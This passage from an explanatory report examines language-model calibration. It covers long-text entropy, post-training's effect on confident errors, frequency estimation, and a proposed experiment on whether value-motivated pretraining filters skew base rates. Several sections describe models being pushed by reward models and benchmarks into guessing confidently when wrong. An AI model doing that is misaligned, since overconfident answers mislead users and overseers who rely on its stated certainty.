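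Calibration is harder for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) used a model's probabilities to compare how unpredictable its own text is with how unpredictable human text is. In a calibrated model, the two would be equal. Text generated by base models became steadily less predictable as it grew longer, probably because small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. For encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models were hardly better than small ones. At a typical rate of improvement, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

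This complicates measuring a filter's effect by having a model write thousands of stories and counting the violent ones, because part of any difference from the real rate would come from drift over the length of the story. Newer model families improved faster with size than older ones, and Cao and colleagues speculate that this is due to changes in the training mix, especially a midtraining stage with better and less varied text. If they are right, reweighting a corpus can improve this form of calibration. Most of the developers have not published their mixes, so Cao and colleagues call for experiments with controlled ones.

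### The effect of post-training

Post-training usually makes calibration worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their developers' instruction-tuned versions of them on about 22,000 factual questions.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
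| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

A confident error is a wrong answer given with at least 95 percent confidence. The post-trained models also gave 8 to 11 percentage points fewer right answers, but if their confidence had stayed the same, this drop could have raised the calibration error by at most 0.11. The chat format explains part of the remaining increase. When Huang and colleagues removed it, post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The exact figures depend on their measure of confidence, which is an average over the tokens of an answer. For answers with several tokens, this average is higher than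 the probability of the whole answer.

The loss function is a likely cause. Preference training rewards a model for making a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and the reward doesn't stop when the probability reaches the true frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss were both better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with log loss restored good calibration in a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

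The way people reward and test models also pushes them towards overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that the reward models used in reinforcement learning often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which gives developers who want high scores a reason to train their models to guess.

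A single number also cannot describe how reliable a post-trained model's confidence is. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a reasoning model's confidence can be useful before it reasons and unreliable afterwards, or the reverse, depending on the training method.

The errors in the table are as large as the one in the police example, where the filter was severe. In a comparison of a finished chatbot with crime statistics, the effect of a pretraining filter would be hard to distinguish from that of post-training, so base models are better for detecting the filter's effect.

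### Frequencies in the world

Even base models are poor at estimating how often something happens. Cruz and colleagues gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in a US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. Those facts don't settle the answer, so a calibrated model would often give a middling probability. When the models chose between two options, their calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for a simple statistical model trained on the survey. Base models gave probabilities too close to 50 percent, while those from post-trained models were too close to 0 or 100.

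This is consistent with the good results on trivia, because the theory covers questions that resemble the training text, and web pages rarely list ten facts about a person followed by their income. The form of the question also matters. When Cruz and colleagues asked for a number instead, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

An overall calibration figure can also hide errors for particular groups. One post-trained model scored Black respondents 17 points lower, on average, than Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the others showed no such gap. A filter that removes more text about one group than another might cause similar errors, so researchers would need to check calibration for each group.

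Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of frequencies. They drew 169 tasks from ten US datasets covering health, drug use, work, crime and other subjects, and scored each model from 0 (no better than an uninformed guess) to 100 (indistinguishable from the data). When the question gave one characteristic, such as age, the best average score was 22 from reading the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, and 41 from asking the model to state the probability. On a set of harder tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models but worse than a rule that always gives the national average. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

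The models did better on FBI arrest statistics than on most other subjects, but those questions were about the sex and race of people arrested for each type of crime, not how common the crimes are. A filter that removed reports of robbery at random could leave the models' answers unchanged and still make robbery seem rarer.

Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach two models the frequencies by fine-tuning them on 2,500 short life stories based on real respondents to a drug-use survey. The share of characters who had tried cocaine, for example, should have matched the share in the survey. They did the same with a health survey. Neither set of stories improved the scores consistently. The conditional formula applies to the next words of a story, and a model that has learned their probabilities may still be unable to use them to answer a direct question. The samples were also small, so these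 results are only weak evidence about pretraining on billions of documents.

### The closest direct evidence

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) compare the confidence of models trained on differently filtered text. They trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each of nine mixes. Web text from FineWeb-Edu, RefinedWeb or DCLM made up 25, 45 or 65 percent of each mix, and code and reference text made up the rest. For each of 20 benchmarks, they recorded every model's accuracy and the average probability it gave to the answer it chose.

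The paper measures calibration as the correlation between accuracy and confidence across benchmarks. The largest changes were in natural language inference, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another.

| Change from RefinedWeb to FineWeb-Edu | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, language inference | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
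| Confidence–accuracy correlation, language inference | −0.80 (from 0.68 to −0.12) | +0.16 |
| Accuracy, science | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |

The educational filter raised accuracy in the small model while the correlation fell sharply, and both effects reversed in the larger model. The accuracy reversal is consistent with *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which found that larger models do best with looser filters, although science scores did not follow that pattern.

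Fan and colleagues treat the correlation as a proxy for calibration, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Here are two invented models that each give the same confidence to every question in a test.

| Test | Model A, accuracy | Model A, confidence | Model B, accuracy | Model B, confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 75% | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 61% | 62% |
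| 3 | 55% | 85% | 62% | 61% |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | 63% | 60% |

The correlation measures whether a model is more confident on the tests where it is more accurate. Model A has a correlation of 1 but a calibration error of 30 points, while Model B has a correlation of −1 but an error of 2 points. Adding 30 points to every confidence doesn't change the correlation. It also can't show whether a model is more confident on the individual questions it gets right.

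The language inference category contains four benchmarks. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, so a fall from 0.68 to −0.12 could easily be noise. FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb are also separate corpora, not one corpus with and without a filter. FineWeb-Edu is filtered for educational quality, not values, and no benchmark in the study tests estimates of how common crime or cruelty is.

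### The missing experiment

Searches of the research literature found no study that tests whether models trained with value-motivated filters give accurate base rates for crime, conflict or misconduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss why filtering seems to remove scientific knowledge more durably than it prevents toxic behaviour, but neither outcome is an estimate of how often something happens. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse, which is different from misjudging how common abuse is.

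The experiment would need four models of the same size, trained for the same number of tokens on versions of one pool. In the police complaints example, investigators upheld 160 of the 320 complaints in the middle group, and the outcome filter deleted 120 of those 160 reports.

| Corpus | What happens to the 320 reports | Predicted chance that a complaint is upheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | All stay | 50% |
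| Context-filtered | The developer deletes 120 at random | 50% |
| Outcome-filtered | The developer deletes 120 with upheld complaints | 20% |
| Labelled | All stay, and those 120 carry a warning label | 50% with no label specified, 20% with a "clean" label |

The context-filtered model separates the effect of having less text about a subject from the effect of a skewed selection. The researchers could keep the training length equal by filling the gaps in both filtered corpora with the same unrelated text.

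The model's probabilities need to be checked against two sources. Reports held out from the unfiltered pool would show whether the filter changed what the model learned from text. Official complaint records that were never in the pool would show whether the model is right about the world. The two checks can give different results because journalists do not report a random sample of complaints. If they covered every upheld complaint but only a quarter of the rejected ones, the odds of a complaint being upheld would be four times too high in the unfiltered text. Deleting three quarters of the reports on upheld complaints would then happen to make the model accurate. A value-motivated filter might have this effect for violent crime, if news and fiction greatly exaggerate how common it is.

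Existing studies got very different results from different methods, so researchers should obtain each probability in three ways: reading the probability of the next words, sampling complete stories, and asking the model for a number. They should test the base models first and then give all four the same post-training. Using at least two model sizes and several runs of each would guard against a reversal like the one Fan and colleagues found.

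The test also needs many cases. With 100 complaints in each group and true rates near 50 percent, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 4 points by chance. *OpenEstimate* (2025) offers a second score that is easier to interpret. It compares a model's error with the error of an estimate based on five random cases from the real data. For complaints with a true rate of 50 percent, that estimate is off by about 13 points on average, so a model that answers 20 percent, which is off by 30 points, is less useful than an estimate from five real complaints.

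The main practical difficulty is keeping the real frequencies out of the rest of the corpus. A police force's annual report may state that investigators upheld 40 percent of complaints, and a filter aimed at descriptions of misconduct could easily miss that sentence. The outcome-filtered model might then write stories in which complaints usually fail, but give the correct percentage when a user asks for it. Researchers could train another pair of models, one with such statistics and one without, to test whether a few accurate sentences are enough to correct the skew caused by thousands of missing reports.
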